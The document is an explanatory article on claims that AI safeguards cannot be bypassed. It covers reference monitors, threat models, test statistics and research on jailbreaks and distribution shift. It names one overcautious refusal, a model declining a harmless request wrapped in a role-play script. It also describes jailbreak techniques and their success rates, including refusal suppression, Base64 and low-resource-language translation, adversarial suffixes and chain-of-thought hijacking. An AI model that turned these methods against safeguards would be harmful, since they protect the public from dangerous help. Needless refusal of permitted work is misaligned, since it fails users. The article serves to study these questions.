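# Claims that AI safeguards cannot be bypassed, and the evidence from jailbreaks and distribution shift

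## What it means to say a safeguard cannot be bypassed

An AI safeguard, or safety layer, is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and a coding assistant's request for permission before it deletes files. Developers and researchers sometimes claim that nobody can bypass a particular safeguard. The computer security term for this property is non-bypassability, which means that no harmful output or action can occur without passing a check that nobody can switch off or evade.

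Saying that a safeguard cannot be bypassed is a far stronger claim than saying that it usually works. Whether it is true depends on who is attacking, what they can access, how long they can keep trying, and what counts as success. The claim is too incomplete to test until someone specifies these details.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can put a safeguard inside the model or around it, usually in one of four places.

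The safeguard that takes the least effort to add is an instruction in the prompt. A company that builds a product on a model normally places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types, and these can include rules such as never disclosing another customer's records. A developer can instead change the model's weights through refusal training, which is further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of sample answers steer the training. A developer can also run a safety classifier alongside the model to flag or block harmful inputs and outputs. The classifier can be a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal state. When the model works as an agent and operates tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service,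 ordinary software can check the model's requests before they reach the tool and block any that break a rule.

Two kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent; the US standards agency NIST (2025) counts it as an attack by the system's own user. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions redirect the model against its user's wishes. Here the user is normally the victim. (NIST's full term is "indirect prompt injection", because it also speaks of "direct" injection when users type instructions that override the system prompt.)

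Where a safeguard is placed matters even when nobody is attacking. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) uses twelve sets of instructions for agents that control things like cameras and door access. One rule allows a living-room camera stream only if every affected resident currently consents. In a simulated environment, each of four models received 108 plainly worded requests that broke such a rule. With nearly all the instructions deleted, the models carried out between 43 and 108 of the forbidden actions. With the rule written into the prompt, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6 carried out none, Qwen3.8:27b one and Gemma4:31b 28. With the same rule in a software check just before the tool, none of the models carried out any. However, GPT-5.6-sol then completed too few legitimate requests to stay within the ten-point loss the study allowed.

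### Anderson's reference monitor

The idea of a check that nobody can avoid is much older than language models. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share computers that held both secret and unclassified data. Its existing defences focused on keeping outsiders away from the machines and did little to stop a legitimate user from writing a program to take over the operating system. Commercial systems of the day had many weaknesses that such a user could exploit.

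James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson attached three criteria to the mechanism:

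1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The check must be tamper-proof because an attacker who can alter it has no need to get past it. It must also be invoked every time. If the system suspends the check for a trusted program, that program becomes part of the security machinery and must itself be tamper-proof and small. The check must be small enough for someone to show that it works in all cases, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying the system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, wrote that small enough means capable of being proved correct.

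A Honeywell computer of the period shows how the criteria work together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Anderson pointed out that if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too long for anyone to verify. Teams had also broken into the system several times, which showed that it was not tamperproof.

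Constant invocation is now usually called complete mediation, which Zhan and colleagues credit to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. It requires an authority check on every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance, when designers are inclined to make exceptions. Reusing the result of an earlier check is also suspect, because the permission may have changed since. An AI agent has this defect if it relies on an approval that its user gave an hour ago and has since withdrawn.

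Present-day agents fall short of Anderson's criteria. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks sat inside individual tools. A file write that the file tool refused went through when the agent used the command line instead. The paper also judged that rules written in the prompt meet none of Anderson's three criteria. A written rule has an effect only if the model follows it, other text in the same prompt can contradict it, and verifying it requires verifying the model. For this reason, several groups now build reference monitors for AI agents outside the model.

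### Going round a check and passing through it

In everyday speech, "bypass" covers two different failures. An attacker may go around the check by using a path it does not cover, as with the command line above. Or the attacker may pass through the check, which runs but wrongly lets something harmful through. For example, someone who guesses a password passes through the login check.

Security evaluators distinguish bypassing a safeguard from attacking it directly. The evaluation method of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for assessing the security of IT products, puts bypassing, direct attacks, tampering, monitoring and misuse under separate headings. For smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC)* (2021) defines non-bypassability to mean that the security functions always run and nobody can circumvent them. A developer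 has to show that the design contains no undocumented path and that no interface offers a way around these functions. The guidance also counts leaks as bypasses, as when a card puts every request through its checks but reveals its secret key through variations in its power consumption.

A classifier that reads every message to and from a chatbot can satisfy complete mediation, because no message avoids it. But a harmful request still gets through if somebody rewords it so that the classifier labels it harmless. A company could truthfully call this classifier non-bypassable in the engineers' sense, even though its customers, who understand the word in the ordinary sense, would count each successful jailbreak as a bypass.

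The two failures also need different evidence. To rule out going round the check, an engineer lists the paths by which a harmful effect could occur and shows that each one leads through it. This is laborious, and engineers miss paths, but the question concerns the structure of a system and can have a definite answer. To rule out passing through, an engineer must show that the check makes no errors on any possible input. This was easier for Anderson's monitor, which only had to look up an entry in a table. A classifier that must judge, for example, whether a paragraph of chemistry gives real help to a poisoner has no such table to consult. It is itself a neural network, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it correct on every message when people do not fully agree on the correct labels.

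In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) specify a check that decides whether an AI system may carry out a single action, such as a bank transfer. In each of 100 trials, they launched 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded. Yet they expressly disclaim complete mediation and "global non-bypassability". Testing the check cannot establish whether there is another route to the bank account, because that depends on how a customer installs the system.

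### The parts of a testable claim

Anderson held that the first step towards a secure system is to define the threats it should be secure against. His own proposal assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works. A spy who logs in with a stolen password has not defeated the reference monitor, because it was not designed to stop him. Anderson concluded that different uses, environments and threats lead to different definitions of a secure system.

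Such a definition is now called a threat model. It specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and what counts as success. In NIST's vocabulary for generative AI, an attacker's goal may be to put a service out of action, corrupt its results, extract private information or obtain forbidden help. Some attackers can only send queries, while others can alter documents that the model will read, plant examples in its training data or change its weights. Their knowledge ranges from "white-box" (the whole system, including the weights) to "black-box" (almost nothing).

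Older security practice has the most to add on the attacker's budget. Evaluators under the Common Criteria rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires, and they judge a product against a stated grade of attacker, from "Basic" up to "High". A product tested at the Basic grade passes even if the evaluators find a flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit, which they record as a "residual vulnerability". The product can therefore hold a valid certificate despite a known flaw, because the certificate never covered the stronger attacker.

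Put together, these parts give a claim that somebody could actually test:

*No attacker of class A, with access X and budget B, achieves harm H on system S with probability above ε.*

The letter ε (epsilon) stands for the small probability that the person making the claim will accept. The table shows the form applied to an imaginary chatbot, and what happens when one part changes.

| Part | In the example | If it changes |
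|---|---|---|
| A: attacker | A member of the public with no training in chemistry | A chemist can spot errors and fill gaps, so an incomplete answer may be enough |
| X: access | Sending text and reading replies | An attacker who holds the weights can retrain the model and run it without the company's classifiers |
| B: budget | 40 hours and 5,000 messages | Software that writes and sends the messages makes a far longer campaign affordable |
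| H: harm | Complete, workable instructions for a nerve agent | If any reply other than a refusal counts, success comes sooner and means less |
| S: system | The public chat service on a stated date, classifiers included | The same model without its classifiers is a different system, and so is next month's version |
| ε: probability | 1% over the whole campaign | At 1% per message, success within 5,000 messages is close to certain |

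The claim is easier to defend if it assumes weaker attackers, narrower access, smaller budgets or a stricter definition of harm. A sceptical reader should therefore ask whether the assumed attacker resembles those the system will face. Read literally, the statement that nobody can bypass a safeguard puts no limit on attacker, access or budget and sets ε at zero. That version is indefensible for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter.

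The claim that no attacker in a given class can bypass a safeguard covers every attacker in that class, including those who think of methods the testers did not. Failed attacks therefore cannot prove the claim, however many there are, though one successful attack within the stated limits refutes it.

Limiting each attacker's chance of success also does not limit the total number of successes. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of bypassing a safeguard, about ten will succeed. In practice one success may be enough, because a person who finds a working jailbreak can publish it for others to copy with almost no effort.

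### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent. The probability that it blocks all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 0.999ⁿ if it fails on one attempt in a thousand.

If each attack on a safeguard has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a developer who runs 1,000 test attacks has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of seeing none succeed. The developer might then report in good faith that all 1,000 failed. If people make 5,000 attempts after release, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5,000), even though the safeguard has not changed. Evaluators under the Common Criteria may use this kind of reasoning instead of further testing when a first result shows that an attack is likely to work after a certain number of tries.

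When a safeguard passes all *n* tests, the usual way to bound its failure rate is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n*. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* tests would still produce no failures 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, three times the true rate in the example.

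A strong claim is hard to establish. To keep the chance that any of 5,000 attempts succeeds below 1%, a safeguard must fail on no more than about two attempts in a million. A developer would need roughly 1.5 million tests without a failure to show that with 95% confidence.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, and they often are not. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the software check let through none of 108 forbidden requests for each model, which would put the bound near 2.8%. But those requests came from only twelve sets of instructions, with three variants of each set and three repetitions of each variant, and the researchers treat the set as the statistical unit. With twelve clean results instead of 108, the exact formula gives a much higher bound: the check could fail at least once in as many as 22% of comparable sets. The researchers state that their zero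 covers only the sample they declared and puts no bound on bypasses they did not observe.

An attacker who chooses inputs creates a worse difficulty, and a larger sample does not cure it. The rule of three describes inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Imagine a classifier that mislabels exactly one of a million phrasings of some harmful request. A tester who tries 1,000 phrasings at random will miss the bad one 99.9% of the time and will report a failure rate below 0.3%. The report is correct, since the true rate is one in a million. It is also of no use against an attacker who has found that phrasing, who will succeed every time. What matters for security is how much work it takes to find such an input, and an average over random inputs contains no information about that. (Even without an attacker, the bound lapses when ordinary use differs from the test conditions, a problem that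 goes by the name of distribution shift.)

Real attackers do not make independent attempts either. They read each refusal, work out what triggered it and change the next message. The most extreme case is an adaptive attack, which someone designs against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one blocked message 5,000 times produces 5,000 blocks. The figure of 99.3% could therefore be too low or too high for a determined attacker. It shows only that 1,000 clean tests provide little reassurance, even on assumptions that leave out the attacker's ingenuity.

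Developers respond by hiring people to attack the system on purpose, which is now called red-teaming. This is closer to the real threat than random testing is, but Anderson had already seen its limits in the "tiger teams" of his day. Their results depended heavily on their members' skill and experience, and repairing the flaws one team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. Every tiger team known to the panel had found a way in. Even so, he wrote, if a team found nothing, one could conclude only that the security state of the system was unknown.

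## Refusal training and the jailbreaks of 2023

Before safety training, a language model refuses very little. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how two such models responded to 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6% of them and Google's Gemma-7B with 85.4%. The safety-trained versions complied with 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

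Refusal training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise, in the basic version,

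E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the predicted rating of answer *y* to request *x*, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage began. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that change. The penalty stops the model from producing strange text that happens to earn high ratings.

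This formula does not reward forgetting, so a model that learned the recipe for a poison during pretraining still has it somewhere in its weights. The training has only made the model unlikely to give the recipe in response to a plain request. Because every reply comes from the retrained weights, an attacker who can only send text cannot avoid this safeguard and has to find an input for which the harmful answer is still probable.

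### Thirty methods against GPT-4 and Claude

Users of ChatGPT began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after its release. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) investigated why these worked in *Jailbroken*. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released that spring, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They assumed an attacker who could type into a chat window but could not see the model's weights, change the system prompt or edit earlier messages.

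The main test used 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the two companies' red-teaming. The companies had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the prompts were hard targets. A second set held 317 prompts that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not have tuned their attacks to it.

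They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each prompt unchanged. The control got GPT-4 to answer one of the 32 prompts and Claude to answer none. Most single tricks worked on fewer than half the prompts, but combinations did far better. The strongest combination worked on 94% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On the larger set, it worked on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. For each of the 32 prompts, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. On the larger set, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of prompts with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

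These percentages measure how often a model failed to refuse. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request. They did not grade the answers' accuracy, though they remark that many looked informative, so the percentages are weaker evidence of how much real help a criminal would have got. On the other hand, the attacker was fairly weak, because the paper's "adaptive" attack only tries everything on a fixed list and counts any success.

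### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two aims against the third. In one technique, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Instruction training favours obeying this harmless-looking demand, and a refusal is then a very improbable continuation. This worked on seven of the 32 prompts with GPT-4, but on only two when the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!". In another technique, the attacker bans the usual wording of refusals. This worked on eight prompts, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules so that they invited apologies.

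The numbers are small, and the enthusiastic phrase had no effect on Claude. Still, these controls are the best evidence in the paper for the first cause, because each keeps the form of the attack and removes only the part that is supposed to make it work.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a vast range of text and safety training covers much less, so a model can understand kinds of requests that it has never learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude could read it, presumably from pretraining, and probably no one had written refusals for Base64 requests. Asking for a Base64 reply to a Base64 request worked on 34% of prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. Wei and colleagues also list ciphers, odd output formats and translation into other languages as examples.

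The researchers acknowledged that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because neither company published its training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for particular failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for the second cause from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

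Claude v1.3 shows why fixing known weaknesses was not enough. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including the popular scripts that worked on GPT-4. It even refused a harmless request wrapped in one of those scripts. But other methods still got it to answer all 32 prompts.

### Whether larger models would fix it

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem by itself. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, which doesn't change with model size. A larger model also has more capabilities that safety training must cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly immune to the Base64 attack because it could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read the encoding, which made it vulnerable to the attack.

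Some of their own data also point the other way. The most successful role-play script worked on 97% of prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. The two models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, but later work has mostly supported the claim about size alone. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared models of many sizes on classification tasks such as spotting spam, and found that without explicit safety training the larger ones were not consistently harder to fool. Size did help when combined with adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model and trains it on the attacks that succeed. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to benefit. At every size in the study, attackers still gained more than defenders from each doubling of computing power, but the trend suggested that defenders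 could eventually gain the advantage.

The second part of the argument is what Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity, meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request that the main model will understand. Parity is persuasive as a necessary condition, but it is clearly not sufficient, because refusal training already meets it in one sense. The same network produces both the refusals and the answers, so GPT-4 could in principle have refused any harmful request it could read. It often did not, because training had not taught it to refuse requests in forms such as Base64.

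Some evidence suggests that capability protects a model against weaker attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The study compares attacker with target, whereas parity concerns safeguard and model, so it tests the parity argument only indirectly. The result is also little reassurance if attackers can use strong models too. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models a set of instructions and left them to attack nine widely used models without further help. They report a success rate of 97.14% pooled across all combinations, which does not separate resistant targets from weak ones.

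### Suffixes that carried over from one model to another

People devised most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*. In the same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a computer could find them. Their program searched for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after a harmful request, that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search needed the model's weights, so they ran it on small open-weight models. A suffix fitted to 25 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B worked on 98 of 100 new requests. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more safety training, the figure was 84.

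They also tried suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have, with a surprising result. They fitted these suffixes to 25 requests using Vicuna, sometimes together with Guanaco, another open-weight model, and tested them on 388 other requests. In this test, they counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked.

| Target | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
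|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figures somewhat favor the attacker, because the researchers drew eight replies for each request and counted a success if any of them complied. The researchers suggest that the GPT models may have been especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output and so resembled them. Claude 2 was much more resistant, answering about eight of the 388 requests. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused even with the suffixes, and got nearly all of them answered.

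This made it harder for anyone writing a threat model to specify the attacker's access. A company could keep its weights secret and still face attacks developed with full access to a different model. The search was also automatic, so blocking one published suffix would not stop the program from producing another. Zou and colleagues pointed to the precedent of image recognition, where small changes to a picture had been fooling classifiers for years and the known defences had serious drawbacks and worked only in narrow cases. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the paper, later said of that field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere", as quoted in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025).

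### Refusals that were only a few tokens deep

The suffix search targeted only the first few words of the reply. The following year, Qi and colleagues offered an explanation of why that was enough. They found that safety training had changed the models' behaviour mainly at the very start of a reply, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

A model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Suppose *h* is a harmful answer to request *x*, and *h*₁ is its first token. Then

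P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can bring the probability of a full harmful answer close to zero by making the model very unlikely to start one, without changing how likely it is to continue once it has started. If something gets the model past the first token, it carries on much as it would have without safety training.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of their 330 harmful instructions. When they made the original Llama, which had no safety training, begin its replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. They also gave the safety-trained model the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given forty. The two models' token probabilities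 differed greatly at the beginning of a harmful answer and much less further in.

Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through a sentence. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it rates the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer.

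Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by writing the missing examples. Each of the 256 examples had a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these, mixed with harmless requests. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score on a standard comparison of answer quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The suffix attack was harder to suppress, with its success rate falling from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another.

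Later work extended this idea. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state, when read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, distinguishes harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. This suggests that the model often represents the harm even while it continues writing. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models.

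### Models that reason about the rules first

According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), earlier methods used the company's written safety rules only to label examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. It also had to answer at once. OpenAI's new method applied to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model that had no safety training. It put the relevant rules in the system prompt, had the model reason about requests using those rules, and saved the reasoning and answers. It then deleted the rules from the saved prompts and trained the model on the resulting examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the rules.

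In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and guessed that GPT-5 might, which would create another vulnerability. OpenAI later published an example in which its o1 model receives a request in ROT13 for help with hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recognises the trick, goes through the policy and refuses. The ability to read ROT13, which an attacker might have exploited, also helps the model refuse. However, this is a single example chosen by the developer, and it does not show how often the model refuses such requests.

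Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, measured how much reasoning helped o1-preview resist attacks. Forty human red-teamers attacked the model at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, and was around 16 at all three middle levels. At the highest level's rate, 5,000 attempts would still produce about 220 successes.

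On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as ignoring a planted instruction to give a wrong answer to a sum, the success rate of automated attacks often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. But when the attacking program sought help with misuse, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. They say the program tended to remove the harmful purpose and ask a general question, which the model's rules allowed it to answer, and the grader still counted the reply as a success. If they are right, more reasoning cannot help much with such requests, because the rule or the definition of harm needs fixing.

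Tests outside OpenAI also found real but uneven gains. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained two small open models on the output of larger reasoning models and attacked them with a program that revises its prompt after each refusal. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The suffix attack of 2023 still succeeded between 5% and 16% of the time in *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which compares six ways of training 7-billion-parameter models for safety.

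Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, led models through long stretches of harmless reasoning before the harmful request took effect. They report success rates of 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The o4-mini result matters most here because OpenAI aligned that series of models by having them reason about safety rules. In open models, whose internals the researchers could inspect, the signal that drives refusal weakened as the reasoning got longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made small open models more robust when the reasoning stayed hidden, but less robust when the intermediate steps were accessible.

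By September 2026 resistance had risen much further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new robustness training, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to reasoning about rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also explains that the fixed prompts in its jailbreak evaluations came from programs instructed to beat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in the comparison. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had kept out of training.

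These evaluations test the model without the classifiers that surround it in the public service. They also include attackers that change tactics over several turns. When an attacker gets *n* attempts, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if all *n* fail, which is much closer to a real threat model than an average over single prompts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the rate implied by the cybersecurity figure, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Astra also did better than its predecessors on the multi-turn test, though OpenAI notes that the test becomes especially demanding as the number of attempts grows.

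## Failures without an attacker: new languages, long conversations and agent tasks

A safeguard can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. A developer may train and test it on short English questions typed into a chat window, and then people use the model in Zulu, or talk to it for six hours, or let it run a web browser. Distribution shift is any such difference between the inputs or settings used in training and testing and those the safeguard meets in use. (A distribution, here, is a statement of how likely each possible input is.)

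### A bound on error in use

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard bound on how badly a classifier can do after a distribution shift. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new, who receives different mail but mostly agrees with the group about what spam is.

Suppose a classifier *h* labels messages as harmful or harmless. Write S for the test conditions and T for the conditions of use, and let ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) be the share of messages that *h* gets wrong in each. Then

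ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

In words, the error in use is at most the error in testing, plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, plus λ. Here λ is the lowest combined error on S and T of any rule the developer could have ended up with. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both settings, and good results on S are a poor guide to T.

Any two of the available rules disagree on some fraction of messages from S and some fraction of messages from T. The distance *d*(S, T) is twice the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules. A change in the messages that cannot affect any rule's output therefore adds nothing to the distance.

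To prove the bound, let *h** be the best joint rule. In use, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h** plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of distance, their disagreement rate is at most ½ *d*(S, T) higher in use than in testing. In testing, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h**) of the time. Adding these gives the bound, because λ is the sum of the error rates of *h** in testing and in use.

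If a classifier errs on 1% of English test messages, the distance term between English and Zulu messages is 20%, and λ is 2%, the bound allows an error of up to 23% in Zulu. The true figure could be far lower. Developers can use unlabelled messages to estimate the distance term, but λ depends on the correct labels in the new setting, which they usually lack. For a large neural network, the bound may also be uninformative. Training could probably produce two networks that agree on nearly every English message and disagree on nearly every Zulu one. The distance term is then close to 100%, and the bound permits any error rate. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding how a good test result can mislead than for certifying a safeguard.

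A jailbreaker in effect chooses T. Ben-David and colleagues assume that messages come independently from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can search for a phrasing the classifier mislabels and then send only that. Even a classifier that mislabels one phrasing in a million is then wrong about every message the attacker sends. The bound still holds, because the attacker has made the distance almost as large as it can be. Random tests, however many, therefore give assurance about the average case but not about such an attacker.

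### New languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 engaged with about 1% of the instructions in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are low-resource languages, meaning little text in them is available for training. Among the four high-resource languages, the highest rate was 6.5%, for Hindi.

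The researchers attribute the result to mismatched generalisation, since GPT-4 could understand Zulu but its safety training had mostly covered English. GPT-4 understood Hmong less well. Two-thirds of its replies in that language were unclear, and only 29% engaged with the request.

They also considered an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages on each instruction and needs only one to work. That attacker succeeded 79% of the time, well above the rate for any single language. Here the attacker chooses the distribution by choosing the language of each request. But even without an attacker, GPT-4 gave the approximately 1.2 billion people who speak low-resource languages weaker protection than it gave English speakers.

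This gap has since shrunk a great deal. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran an older set of harmful prompts, MultiJail, on 13 models in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was slightly negative. The paper states that the gap was within one point of zero for every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although it lists Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1-8B, but Mistral's is the only positive gap the paper marks as significant.

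Smaller tests also find that some gap remains in some models. For example, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translations of them into five other languages. By the rule of three, no failures in 75 tests is still compatible with an English rate of about 4%. A program both translated the prompts and labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, which included some of the worst results.

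A shift can also make a model safer. The main experiment by Lee and colleagues used 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and military secrets, most of which included a jailbreak technique. Korean translators translated each task into Korean, and where a task named American places or agencies, they also made versions with Korean ones. Answers to the Korean-language versions scored about 10 points lower on average on a harm scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with getting an untraceable gun in Dallas, but refused when the request named the Korean city of Incheon.

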